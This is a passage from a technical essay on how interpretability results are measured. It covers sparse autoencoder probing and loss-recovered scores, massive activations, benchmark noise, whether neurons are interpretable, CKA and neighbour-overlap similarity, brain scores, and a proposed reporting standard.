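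The latent was considerably more accurate than the dense probe on the mislabeled sentences. This is weaker evidence for SAEs than it seems, because the correct answer for a mislabeled sentence is always the opposite of CoLA's label, so a probe can gain accuracy on these sentences just by fitting CoLA's labels less closely. When all the sentences were scored against the corrected labels, the two were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse than the dense probe on the sentences CoLA had labeled correctly.

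Later work has not established that SAE probes outperform dense ones. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE probes beat dense ones on safety-related datasets when the probes used every latent, reduced each to on or off, and pooled over tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the dense probes in that comparison used only one token, and in their own tests the on-or-off step made no significant difference. According to Chanin, a Google DeepMind team also reported negative results on a safety-related probing task in 2025. SAEs may still have an advantage when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for, since a dense probe needs labels for a concept before it can find it.

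### Loss recovered

Probing tests only whether latents are useful for detection. To test how much an SAE preserves of what the model itself needs, researchers replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and measure the model's loss on ordinary text. Many papers turn the result into a percentage, the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{floor}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{floor}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

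L_floor is the loss when the layer passes on no information about the text. Evaluators can get this floor by setting the activations to zero or by replacing each of them with the average activation, and the choice can change the score a lot. Take a model with a normal loss of 3.0 and a loss of 3.3 with the SAE in place. If zeroing the activations gives a loss of 12.0, the score is

$$\frac{12.0 - 3.3}{12.0 - 3.0} = \frac{8.7}{9.0} \approx 97\%$$

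If the average activation gives a loss of 6.0, the same SAE scores

$$\frac{6.0 - 3.3}{6.0 - 3.0} = \frac{2.7}{3.0} = 90\%$$

The SAE raises the loss by the same amount in both cases, but the unrecovered share of the loss triples from 3.3% to 10%.

A zero activation is a generous floor because the later layers were not trained on one and may produce confident but wrong predictions. The floor of 12.0 in the example is worse than the loss of about 10.8 (ln 50,000) that a model would get by giving equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens.

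The choice of floor doesn't affect the ranking of SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, as long as they are all scored with the same floor. It can reverse the ranking of SAEs trained on different layers. Suppose zeroing another layer raises the loss only from 3.0 to 4.0, and an SAE there raises it to 3.1. This SAE scores 90% with the zero floor, below the 97% in the first example, although it raises the loss by only a third as much.

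*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports the increase in loss itself, which it calls the splice cost. This measure needs no floor. In the first example the splice cost is 0.3, which multiplies perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, by e^0.3, or about 1.35. A 35% increase in perplexity sounds much worse than 97% of loss recovered, though both describe the same SAE.

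### One direction that dominates the variance

Explained variance also depends on scale in a way that is easy to miss, because it weights each direction by its variance. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few positions in the text. Delisle and Tan studied ten models and found that these massive activations could put between 70% and 99.9% of a middle layer's variance along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE can then get a nearly perfect score mostly by reconstructing that one direction well.

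If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, the unexplained share U splits into two parts:

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{first}} + (1 - w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

The SAEs reconstructed the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first term is close to zero and

$$U_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{U_{\text{total}}}{1 - w}$$

For GPT-2, the dominant direction accounts for 97.0% of the variance (w = .970), and the SAEs explained 99.6% of the total. The unexplained 0.4% is about 13% of the variance outside the dominant direction (0.4% / .03). The effect was most extreme for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Copying only the dominant direction would have explained about 99.9% of Qwen's total variance, and this baseline should have been reported next to the SAE score.

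Delisle and Tan trained small SAEs, with four latents per coordinate, on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, so the 33.0% is not an estimate for SAEs in general. The formula, however, applies to any SAE that reconstructs the dominant direction well. Some published SAEs are less affected because their makers normalized the activations first. For Gemma Scope 2, a large public collection, the unexplained share is about 2.1 times as high outside the dominant direction as overall.

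Explained variance also depends on which tokens the evaluator includes. Massive activations often occur at the first position in a text. When Delisle and Tan left out that position, the dominant direction's share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but was still 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Two papers could therefore report very different explained variances for the same Llama SAE if only one of them skipped the first token.

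The dominant direction also distorts rankings of latents by importance. Researchers often rank latents by how much the model's loss rises when they remove each one. In five of the ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

This happens because these SAEs limit how many latents are active but not how large their values are. One latent can represent the dominant direction alone, or several can each point partly along it while their other components cancel. Both solutions fit equally well, so different training runs produce different combinations. When several latents share the direction, removing one breaks the cancellation, which worsens the model's performance and makes that latent look important.

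As a remedy, Delisle and Tan subtracted the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across whole dictionaries, however, the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations don't explain most of the disagreement between seeds that Paulo and Belrose found.

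Even without a dominant direction, SAEs that reconstruct activations better can have latents that are less stable under paraphrase. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 that allowed 32, 64 or 128 active latents per token. As the limit rose, reconstruction error in the widest SAEs fell from 1.35 to 0.89. The probability that a rare latent stayed active when someone paraphrased the text also fell, from .645 to .497 averaged over all widths. Dictionary width changed this probability by only about two percentage points. A larger limit admits latents that barely qualify as active, and a small change in wording is enough to make them inactive.

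### How reliable are the benchmark scores?

Someone choosing between two SAEs also needs to know how large a difference in score has to be before it means anything. Chanin's thresholds for a reliable difference, two of which came up earlier, come from running each SAEBench test five times on one SAE with different random seeds. If single scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of s√2. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of s, a reliable difference at the 95% level must be at least

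$$2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For a selection of the tests, this gives:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on five latents, 113 datasets | .800 | .008 |
| Probe on five latents, 5 datasets | .852 | .012 |
| Auto-interpretability | .839 | .016 |
| Probe on one latent, 5 datasets | .722 | .035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | .174 | .031 |
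| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | .351 | .086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | .094 | .083 |

The probing test on 113 datasets, which SAEBench adopted from Kantamneni and colleagues, is the most reliable test Chanin examined. The two least reliable tests both remove latents. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as a set in which every doctor is a man. The evaluator removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, the evaluator removes the latents most important for detecting one profession and checks whether this harms that profession's probe more than the probes for other professions.

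When the evaluator removed 500 latents, both scores got worse as training proceeded. The spurious correlation removal score also declined for two of four SAEs at its usual setting of ten latents. A researcher who relied on these scores would stop training early or not train at all.

Chanin's experiments on artificial data make it unlikely that scores fall because training an SAE to reconstruct activations really makes it worse at separating concepts. The true features are known in this data, so one can build a perfect SAE, yet at the usual setting it scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. With 500 latents removed, SAEs whose directions matched the true features more closely tended to score lower on this test (rank correlation −.64). For targeted probe perturbation at ten latents, the correlation was about zero (−.03). Chanin advises against using either test.

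Most published comparisons are between SAEs that differ in only one detail, so Chanin also trained four variants of one design, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than the noise between seeds and between stages of training. Four of the seven measure reconstruction. The other three are the probes on one latent and on five latents, both with 113 datasets, and part of a test that edits one fact about an entity and checks whether other facts change. On several of the remaining metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed.

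Some of the 34 metrics are the same test at different settings, so their failures aren't all independent. The four variants may also be almost equally good, in which case failing to separate them isn't a flaw in the metric. Either way, when a paper trains each variant once and picks the one with the highest score as the best, the result will often be due to chance.

Some tests also don't measure the quality of the SAE's decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents and left the encoder alone, which ruins the reconstruction. Probing accuracy with five latents barely changed (.858 to .857), and auto-interpretability stayed at .790. SAEs trained with frozen random decoders also scored high. An SAE with entirely random weights, adjusted to have the same number of active latents, reached .744 in the probing test. If guessing would score .5, the random SAE's lead over guessing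 is about two thirds of the trained SAE's.

### Are neurons interpretable after all?

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Models and tools have improved since then, but the two figures also count different things.

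The neurons in this dispute are hidden units of a transformer's MLP blocks, whereas the k-neuron probes described earlier use coordinates of the residual stream, the running total passed between layers. An MLP applies its nonlinearity to each hidden unit separately, which gives concepts a reason to line up with hidden units. No similar reason applies to coordinates of the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents.

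In most recent models, the activation of such a neuron is a product:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g) \times u$$

Here g (the gate) and u are two weighted sums of the block's input. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small negative ones. Since u can have either sign, the activation a can be strongly positive or negative. The neuron then adds a times a fixed vector w to the running total, so a positive activation moves the total in the direction of w and a negative one moves it in the direction of −w. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation.

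Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately can greatly overstate how many neurons have just one job. Suppose that 180 of the 200 poles in a set of 100 neurons have one main job. The other 20 poles belong to between 10 and 20 neurons, which leaves 80 to 90 neurons with a single job at each pole. But those two jobs may differ. A neuron whose positive pole responds to French and whose negative pole responds to baseball adds two single-job poles to the count, even though the neuron as a whole has two jobs. So if 90% of poles have one main job, anywhere from 0% to 90% of whole neurons could have just one.

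There are good reasons to count poles. A neuron can't be positive and negative at the same time, and its two signs have opposite effects on the running total, so later layers can respond to them differently. The latents of a typical SAE are never negative, so a pole is a fairer match for a latent than a whole neuron is. But the same reasoning would allow neurons to be split further. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that g and u can each be positive or negative, and that the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions. Counting each combination as a unit would presumably raise the share of units with one job again, without any change to the network.

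In their definition of a polysemantic neuron, Barez and colleagues require the activation to be "large" for each concept but don't say whether a negative value counts. The neuron for French and baseball is polysemantic if "large" means far from zero, but if it means large and positive, the negative pole doesn't count.

### Strong activations, weak activations and outputs

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure also depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one regards as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which Cammarata regards as offshoots of its main function. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that closer to 97% of poles aren't arbitrary mixtures.

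*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives some idea of how much the weak activations matter. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP block's output from its input. The paper treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and measures how well one can tell texts that activate one unit from texts that activate others. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on samples from the whole range of activations.

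In Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) defend the focus on strong activations. They studied a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have either one mode of operation or one that matters far more than the rest, though they agree that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

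The 92.2% figure excludes a shared expert that is active on every token. According to inneratom-ai, when that expert is included, the same procedure keeps about 18% of neurons instead of about 8%. The post also measures how many neurons each of 23 models needs to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Whether larger models look cleaner or messier therefore depends on whether one reports the share or the count. Neither trend shows whether each neuron has a single function, and inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% claim directly.

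In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic looked at what each neuron adds to the running total, instead of only at the texts that activate it. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The words "at once" make this a different claim from Cammarata's. A neuron that adds information about French in one text and baseball in another would pass, because it never contributes both at once, even though it has two functions. The 1% is the more relevant figure for a later layer using the output on a particular text, but it is less relevant to someone who wants to give each neuron a single label.

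One of their examples shows how much a neuron's interpretation depends on the sign of its activation and on whether one looks at its inputs or its output. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name John in two unrelated settings: text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but its output has one simple effect. The neuron promotes John when its activation is negative, so it adds −w. A researcher who looked up the tokens that w promotes would therefore get the effect backwards, and an existing automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

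*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five standards researchers use to judge whether a unit has a single meaning: it responds to a coherent set of inputs, detects a particular concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or can't be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one standard and fail another, as the neuron for John does. Some disagreement about neurons is therefore about which standard to apply.

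Other critics doubt the evidence itself. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. That estimate could be right even if most neurons have one main job, because labeling every neuron would not explain how millions of them work together.

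Neurons, like latents, can be compared with other practical methods. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons to detect harmful text without using labeled examples. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

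## Measuring how similar two representations are

The scores so far compare a representation with labels, with descriptions or with its own reconstruction. Researchers also compare whole representations with each other, for instance to argue that two networks have learned the same thing or that a language model resembles a brain. To do this, they give both systems the same n inputs, work out which inputs are close to each other within each system, and measure how well the two patterns agree. They can't compare the representations coordinate by coordinate, because the fifth coordinate of one network doesn't correspond to the fifth coordinate of another.

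### Two common scores

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. Put one system's vectors in the rows of a matrix X and the other's in the rows of Y, and subtract its mean from each column. The table K = XXᵀ then holds the dot product of every input with every other input in the first system, and L = YYᵀ does the same for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of these two tables, each read as one long vector:

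$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 if Y is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of X.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores the size of the similarities. For each input i, list its k nearest neighbours in the first system, N_X(i), and in the second, N_Y(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

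$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

### What unrelated representations score

Suppose X and Y each have d columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so they have nothing in common. Each diagonal entry of K and L is the dot product of a vector with itself, which is about d. The other entries are dot products of unrelated vectors, so they average 0 and are typically about √d in size.

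In the numerator of CKA, the n diagonal entries contribute about d² each, and the positive and negative products of the other entries cancel. In the denominator they don't cancel, because they are squared, and roughly n² of them contribute d each. The result is

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{n d^2}{n d^2 + n^2 d} = \frac{d}{n + d}$$

Two unrelated representations get a similarity score of about .8 with 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 inputs, but .2 with 256 dimensions. A reader who assumes that unrelated representations score 0 would conclude that wide networks have very similar representations and narrow ones don't.

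Scores are also inflated when the representations really are similar. If two 4,096-dimensional Gaussian representations have a true CKA of .25, the same calculation for 1,024 inputs gives .85, only .05 above the score for unrelated representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that for a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA in this setting approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true value.

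Since the diagonal causes the problem, the remedy is to leave it out. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals of K and L to zero and replaces the numerator with

$$\text{HSIC}_u(K, L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\text{tr}(KL) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top K \mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top L \mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top K L \mathbf{1}\right]$$

where **1** is a column of ones and K and L come from the vectors before centring. The first term compares the off-diagonal entries, and the other two do the centring without bringing the diagonal back. The denominator becomes the square root of HSIC_u(K, K) times HSIC_u(L, L). Unrelated representations then score about 0, sometimes slightly below.

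The formula d/(n + d) is only a guide for real networks, because it assumes that all directions vary equally. When they don't, we have to replace d with an effective dimension, which is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. In a layer where one direction holds 97% of the variance, as in the GPT-2 example of the previous section, the effective dimension is barely above 1 and the floor is close to zero. We therefore have to measure the floor for each pair of networks.

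Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower floor, which doesn't depend on width. If the two lists are unrelated, each neighbour in one has a k/(n − 1) chance of being in the other. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is 10/1,023, or just under .01.

### Do vision and language models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and on different kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. Their main evidence comes from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then measured how much each image's ten nearest neighbours overlapped with those of its caption, using the best-matching pair of layers. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision models.

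The highest score was .16, meaning that an image and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether this is strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain. They report in an appendix that they first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, and that they preferred a measure that doesn't depend on the exact similarity of unrelated things, "such as an orange and Bill Gates". That argument is reasonable, but they chose the measure after seeing that CKA gave a weaker result.

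Two features of the networks could produce such a trend without any convergence. Better language models tend to be wider, which raises the floor of CKA. They also tend to have more layers, so the search for the best-matching pair has more chances to find a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling, much as Fournier and colleagues did for word pairs:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
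2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, use the same shuffle for every layer, and keep the highest score again.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the results exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

A perfect match still scores 1, and anything typical of mismatched captions scores 0. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and correlated each measure with the language models' ability:

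| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | .86 | .45 |
| Debiased CKA | .65 | −.01 |
| Overlap of 10 neighbours | .85 | .84 |
| Overlap of 100 neighbours | .79 | .79 |

All 204 pairs were significantly more similar than shuffled ones on both kinds of measure. Calibration removed most of the growth in CKA with ability. Gröger and colleagues say that this trend disappears, which describes debiased CKA better than ordinary CKA, where a correlation of .45 remains. The trend in neighbour overlap hardly changed because chance scores on that measure are so low. If the overlaps of different inputs were independent, chance scores would have a standard deviation of about .001, so even the highest of several hundred layer pairs would reach only about .013, and neither width nor depth could produce a score of .16.

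Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on local relations (which inputs are near which) but not on global geometry or exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once, because CKA is both more global than neighbour overlap and more sensitive to distances. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, then counts the links that the two sets share. After calibration, this measure also rose with the models' ability, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was .97.

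That is weaker evidence for global convergence than it seems, because the two measures were bound to agree to some extent. The shortest network always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are nearest-neighbour links.

You and colleagues also gave less credit for a shared neighbour if the two systems disagreed about its distance. As they made this requirement stricter, the neighbour score fell to 86%, 39% and then 6% of its original value. By my calculation from their formula, a typical difference of about 17% between the two distances would produce all three figures. Whether that counts as disagreement depends on the tolerance one sets, so the percentages alone are not very informative. The advantage of more capable models also shrank as the requirement became stricter, and this result is more informative.

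### How large is .16?

A floor shows what no relation looks like, but a reader also needs to know what a close relation would score. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, provide several comparisons on the same kind of Wikipedia data, again with ten neighbours:

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Chance | .01 |
| SigLIP 2, its image and text encoders | .08 |
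| A vision model and a language model (DINOv3 and Qwen3 8B) | .14 |
| CLIP, its image and text encoders | .20 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, images and text | .22 |
| Two language models | about .5 |
| Two vision models | .54 |

SigLIP 2, CLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding were trained on images and text together, so .16 is respectable for two models with no training on each other's kind of data. On data with better captions, separately trained models even score higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2. But CLIP's score is not a ceiling, because CLIP is trained to match each image with its own caption, not to give images and captions the same neighbours. Pairs of models that take the same kind of input are closer to a ceiling, and they score about three times as high.

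The number of inputs also affects the score. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, and in such a small collection the nearest image to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept 1,024 images and captions as queries but enlarged the collection searched for neighbours to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from .135 to .008. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between .35 and .62 in the enlarged collections, so a larger collection doesn't automatically cause such a fall. When k stayed at 1% of the collection as the collection grew, the score between vision and language was stable.

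As the collection grows from 1,024 inputs to 15 million, the score falls from .135 to .008 but rises relative to chance, from about 14 times the chance level to about 12,000 times. (Koepke and colleagues give the second ratio as 800, which is the figure for one million inputs.) They argue that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so an overlap of 1% can't be convergence, however far above chance it is. This seems right as an objection to the claim that models arrive at the same representation, but the ratio still shows that the two kinds of model share much more than chance would produce.

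Some of the missing agreement could be due to short captions, which leave out details such as the angle of a car. Koepke and colleagues tested this with longer descriptions of ImageNet photographs. Agreement improved up to about 100 to 250 words and then stopped improving, still below the agreement between two vision models. The size of the gap again depended on the measure. Agreement between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of that between vision models in CKA, which a few large directions dominate, but only 51% to 58% in a measure that ranks all the pairwise distances.

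Researchers still disagree about whether the trend continues in newer models. Koepke and colleagues found that it levelled off on the original Wikipedia data when they measured ability with tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst and colleagues found a correlation of .66 between alignment and scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, when they used detailed captions written by people, compared with .46 on the Wikipedia data. They attribute the difference to cleaner and more informative captions. But with only 21 language models, the 95% intervals are roughly .32 to .85 and .04 to .74, so the two correlations may not really differ. Both studies also measure alignment using ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, so their results concern coarse agreement.

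The hypothesis therefore exaggerates a real similarity. Vision and language models represent roughly the same things as alike, and among the models Huh and colleagues studied, the more capable ones matched more closely. The growth in global similarity came largely from width and depth, and nobody has shown that the models approach a single representation in detail. Theory may eventually help predict when they should. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) derives conditions under which two kinds of data lead to the same solution up to a rotation. A rotation preserves every distance, so this would be a much stronger match than shared neighbours, but one condition is that training pairs in both kinds of data relate the same states of the world.

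### Similarity to the brain

CKA's floor is a bigger problem with brain recordings, because expensive scanner time limits the number of images and each recording has many measurements. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared two vision networks with the brain activity of people looking at photographs. They used 720 images for functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, and 1,854 for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks magnetic fields. They then shuffled the brain data so that each image was paired with the response to a different image.

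Shuffling the data barely changed ordinary CKA, which was slightly higher for the correct order than for the shuffled one in the fMRI data and equal for both in the MEG data. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data. For correctly ordered data, it was slightly positive for fMRI and showed no similarity for MEG. A paper that reported only ordinary CKA would have found a strong resemblance in both datasets, and the MEG result would have been entirely an artefact.

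Studies of language often use other measures. In *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024) compared 23 language models with fMRI recordings. They correlated each model's table of pairwise dissimilarities with the brain's, and found that similarity rose with model size and training data. Unrelated representations score about zero on this measure at any width, so the above-zero scores that CKA can give unrelated representations can't explain the result. But a simple property that affects both the model and the brain, such as sentence length, could raise the score.

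The most common measure is a brain score. People read or listen to a text in a scanner, and researchers run the same text through a language model. For each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, they fit a linear regression that predicts its activity from the model's activations. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity on text the regression has not seen. Activations that don't help predict brain activity should score zero if the test data are independent of the training data.

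They often aren't, because brain signals change slowly. Suppose a quarter of the variance in a voxel's responses stays constant throughout a passage of four sentences, perhaps because of drift in the scanner, and the rest is noise. If we pick test sentences at random, the other three sentences of the passage will usually be in the training data. A predictor that knows only which passage a sentence belongs to can average those three responses, and its predictions will correlate with the measured ones at

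$$\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{0.25 + 0.75/3}} \approx .35$$

If we hold out whole passages instead, the correlation drops to zero. (These numbers are invented.)

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found this problem in three datasets from an influential study by Schrimpf and colleagues. With shuffled splits, a trivial feature that recorded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than language models did and accounted for most of the variance they explained. High scores from shuffled splits are therefore largely an artefact.

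Feghhi and colleagues then held out continuous stretches of text and looked for simpler explanations of what remained. The relevant quantity is the variance that a language model explains beyond simple features:

$$R^2(\text{simple features and model}) - R^2(\text{simple features})$$

On fMRI recordings of people reading short passages, untrained language models explained no brain activity beyond what a sentence's length and its position in the passage explained. Some researchers had taken these models' surprisingly high brain scores as a sign that the transformer design itself is brain-like. For trained models, length, position and static word embeddings (with each pronoun replaced by what it refers to) accounted for most of the score, and context and sentence structure added a small amount.

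So trained models do predict something about language in the brain, but much of what they predict reflects which words a sentence contains. That is a real correspondence, though much less striking than shared computation. A larger comparison, *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), supports a similar conclusion. It reports that language models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But neither how predictable the words were nor how far the model compressed its information matched the pattern of brain scores across layers. One would expect a match if prediction or compression explained the resemblance.

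*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) defends brain scores by arguing that the correlations are specific to human language. This would rule out the idea that any large network would do as well, but word meaning alone could still explain the correlations.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports an intervention, which is potentially better evidence. The researchers trained language models to predict brain activity poorly while still modelling the same text well. The altered models lost linguistic competence, especially on tasks about meaning and syntax, and the paper concludes that brain alignment is necessary for that competence. This conclusion depends on what else the training removed. If brain scores come mostly from word meanings, training can lower a model's score by removing information about word meanings. The model would then do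 worse on tasks about meaning even if its computations had never resembled the brain's.

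## What a paper should report

Most of the corrections described so far came from other researchers, often years after the original claim. Linzen published baselines for word analogies three years after Mikolov and colleagues made the analogies famous, and Gröger and colleagues recalibrated the similarity of vision and language models two years after Huh and colleagues measured it. The original researchers could have computed most of these numbers. A reporting standard would require them in the original paper, next to the claim.

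The table lists nine things to report, with a known case that each would have exposed and the people who proposed or used it.

| What to state | How to compute it | What it would have exposed | Proposed or used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers allowed, and the score with every answer allowed | Repeat the search over the whole vocabulary | Analogy accuracy of .21 behind a score of .74 | Linzen; Nissim and colleagues |
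| The simplest baseline that ignores the claimed structure | Delete that structure from the method and keep the rest | Plurals that a nearest-neighbour search solves 70% of the time | Linzen |
| A matched null model | Run the same analysis with random labels, weights or directions | Random networks whose latents get high description scores | Hewitt and Liang; Heap and colleagues; Korznikov and colleagues |
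| The strongest rival source of the signal | Give the rival the same inputs and tuning | SAE probes that won mainly because the dense probe saw one token | Kantamneni and colleagues |
| How the researchers chose units and examples, with a random sample | Draw the sample before looking at any unit | A few abstract latents standing in for millions | Templeton and colleagues |
| The result on a second dataset | Repeat the whole analysis on different text | A BERT neuron with a different meaning in each corpus | Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues |
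| The spread across seeds and the smallest reliable difference | Rerun with at least five seeds | "Best" SAE variants that change with the seed | Chanin |
| All settings tried | Score every reasonable combination | Circuits whose location depends on the metric | Mahale |
| A claim worded to match the measure | Name the operation that produced the score | Decodable information described as a computation | Joshi and colleagues |

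Some items won't apply to a given paper. For example, a probing study has no excluded answers to restore. But an author who skips an item should be able to say why.

### Declaring the task

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a pipeline that starts before there is any score to report. The researcher first declares a task, which consists of the questions an explanation should answer (μ), the kinds of explanation that are allowed (ℰ), and a measure of error (D). An explanation e then has an average error of

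$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\right]$$

For a part-of-speech probe, each question is which tag goes with an activation, the allowed explanations are linear classifiers, and the error is the share of wrong tags. For a circuit, a question might be what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is switched off.

The lowest average error that any allowed explanation can reach is the residual risk. A high value is a sign of the misspecification described earlier, and it can occur although the effect is beyond doubt. Take the claim that each inflection, such as the plural, corresponds to one fixed offset. If we scale every offset to length 1 and replace it with the average offset of its relation, the share of squared length that remains unexplained is

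$$1 - \text{OCS} - \frac{1 - \text{OCS}}{N}$$

where OCS is the average cosine between two offsets and N is the number of word pairs. Fournier and colleagues found an OCS of .295 for inflections in the Google News vectors, with 50 pairs per relation, so the residual is about .69. The shared direction is easy to detect, but it leaves more than two thirds of the squared length unexplained. A paper that reported only the detection would give a very different impression.

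If several explanations fit the evidence equally well, the paper should list them all instead of presenting whichever one the method happened to return. If at least one explanation answers every question correctly, asking fewer questions can't shorten the list, because those that answered them all correctly will still answer the rest correctly.

The remaining steps are to measure uncertainty by resampling the data or varying the seeds and settings, test the result against computational nulls, and state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. *The Dead Salmons* calls for every paper to state its nulls, uncertainty and scope, but treats the notation as optional. Researchers who follow the pipeline can still declare a task that suits a favourite explanation, but readers can see that they have done so.

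### Baselines, rivals and nulls

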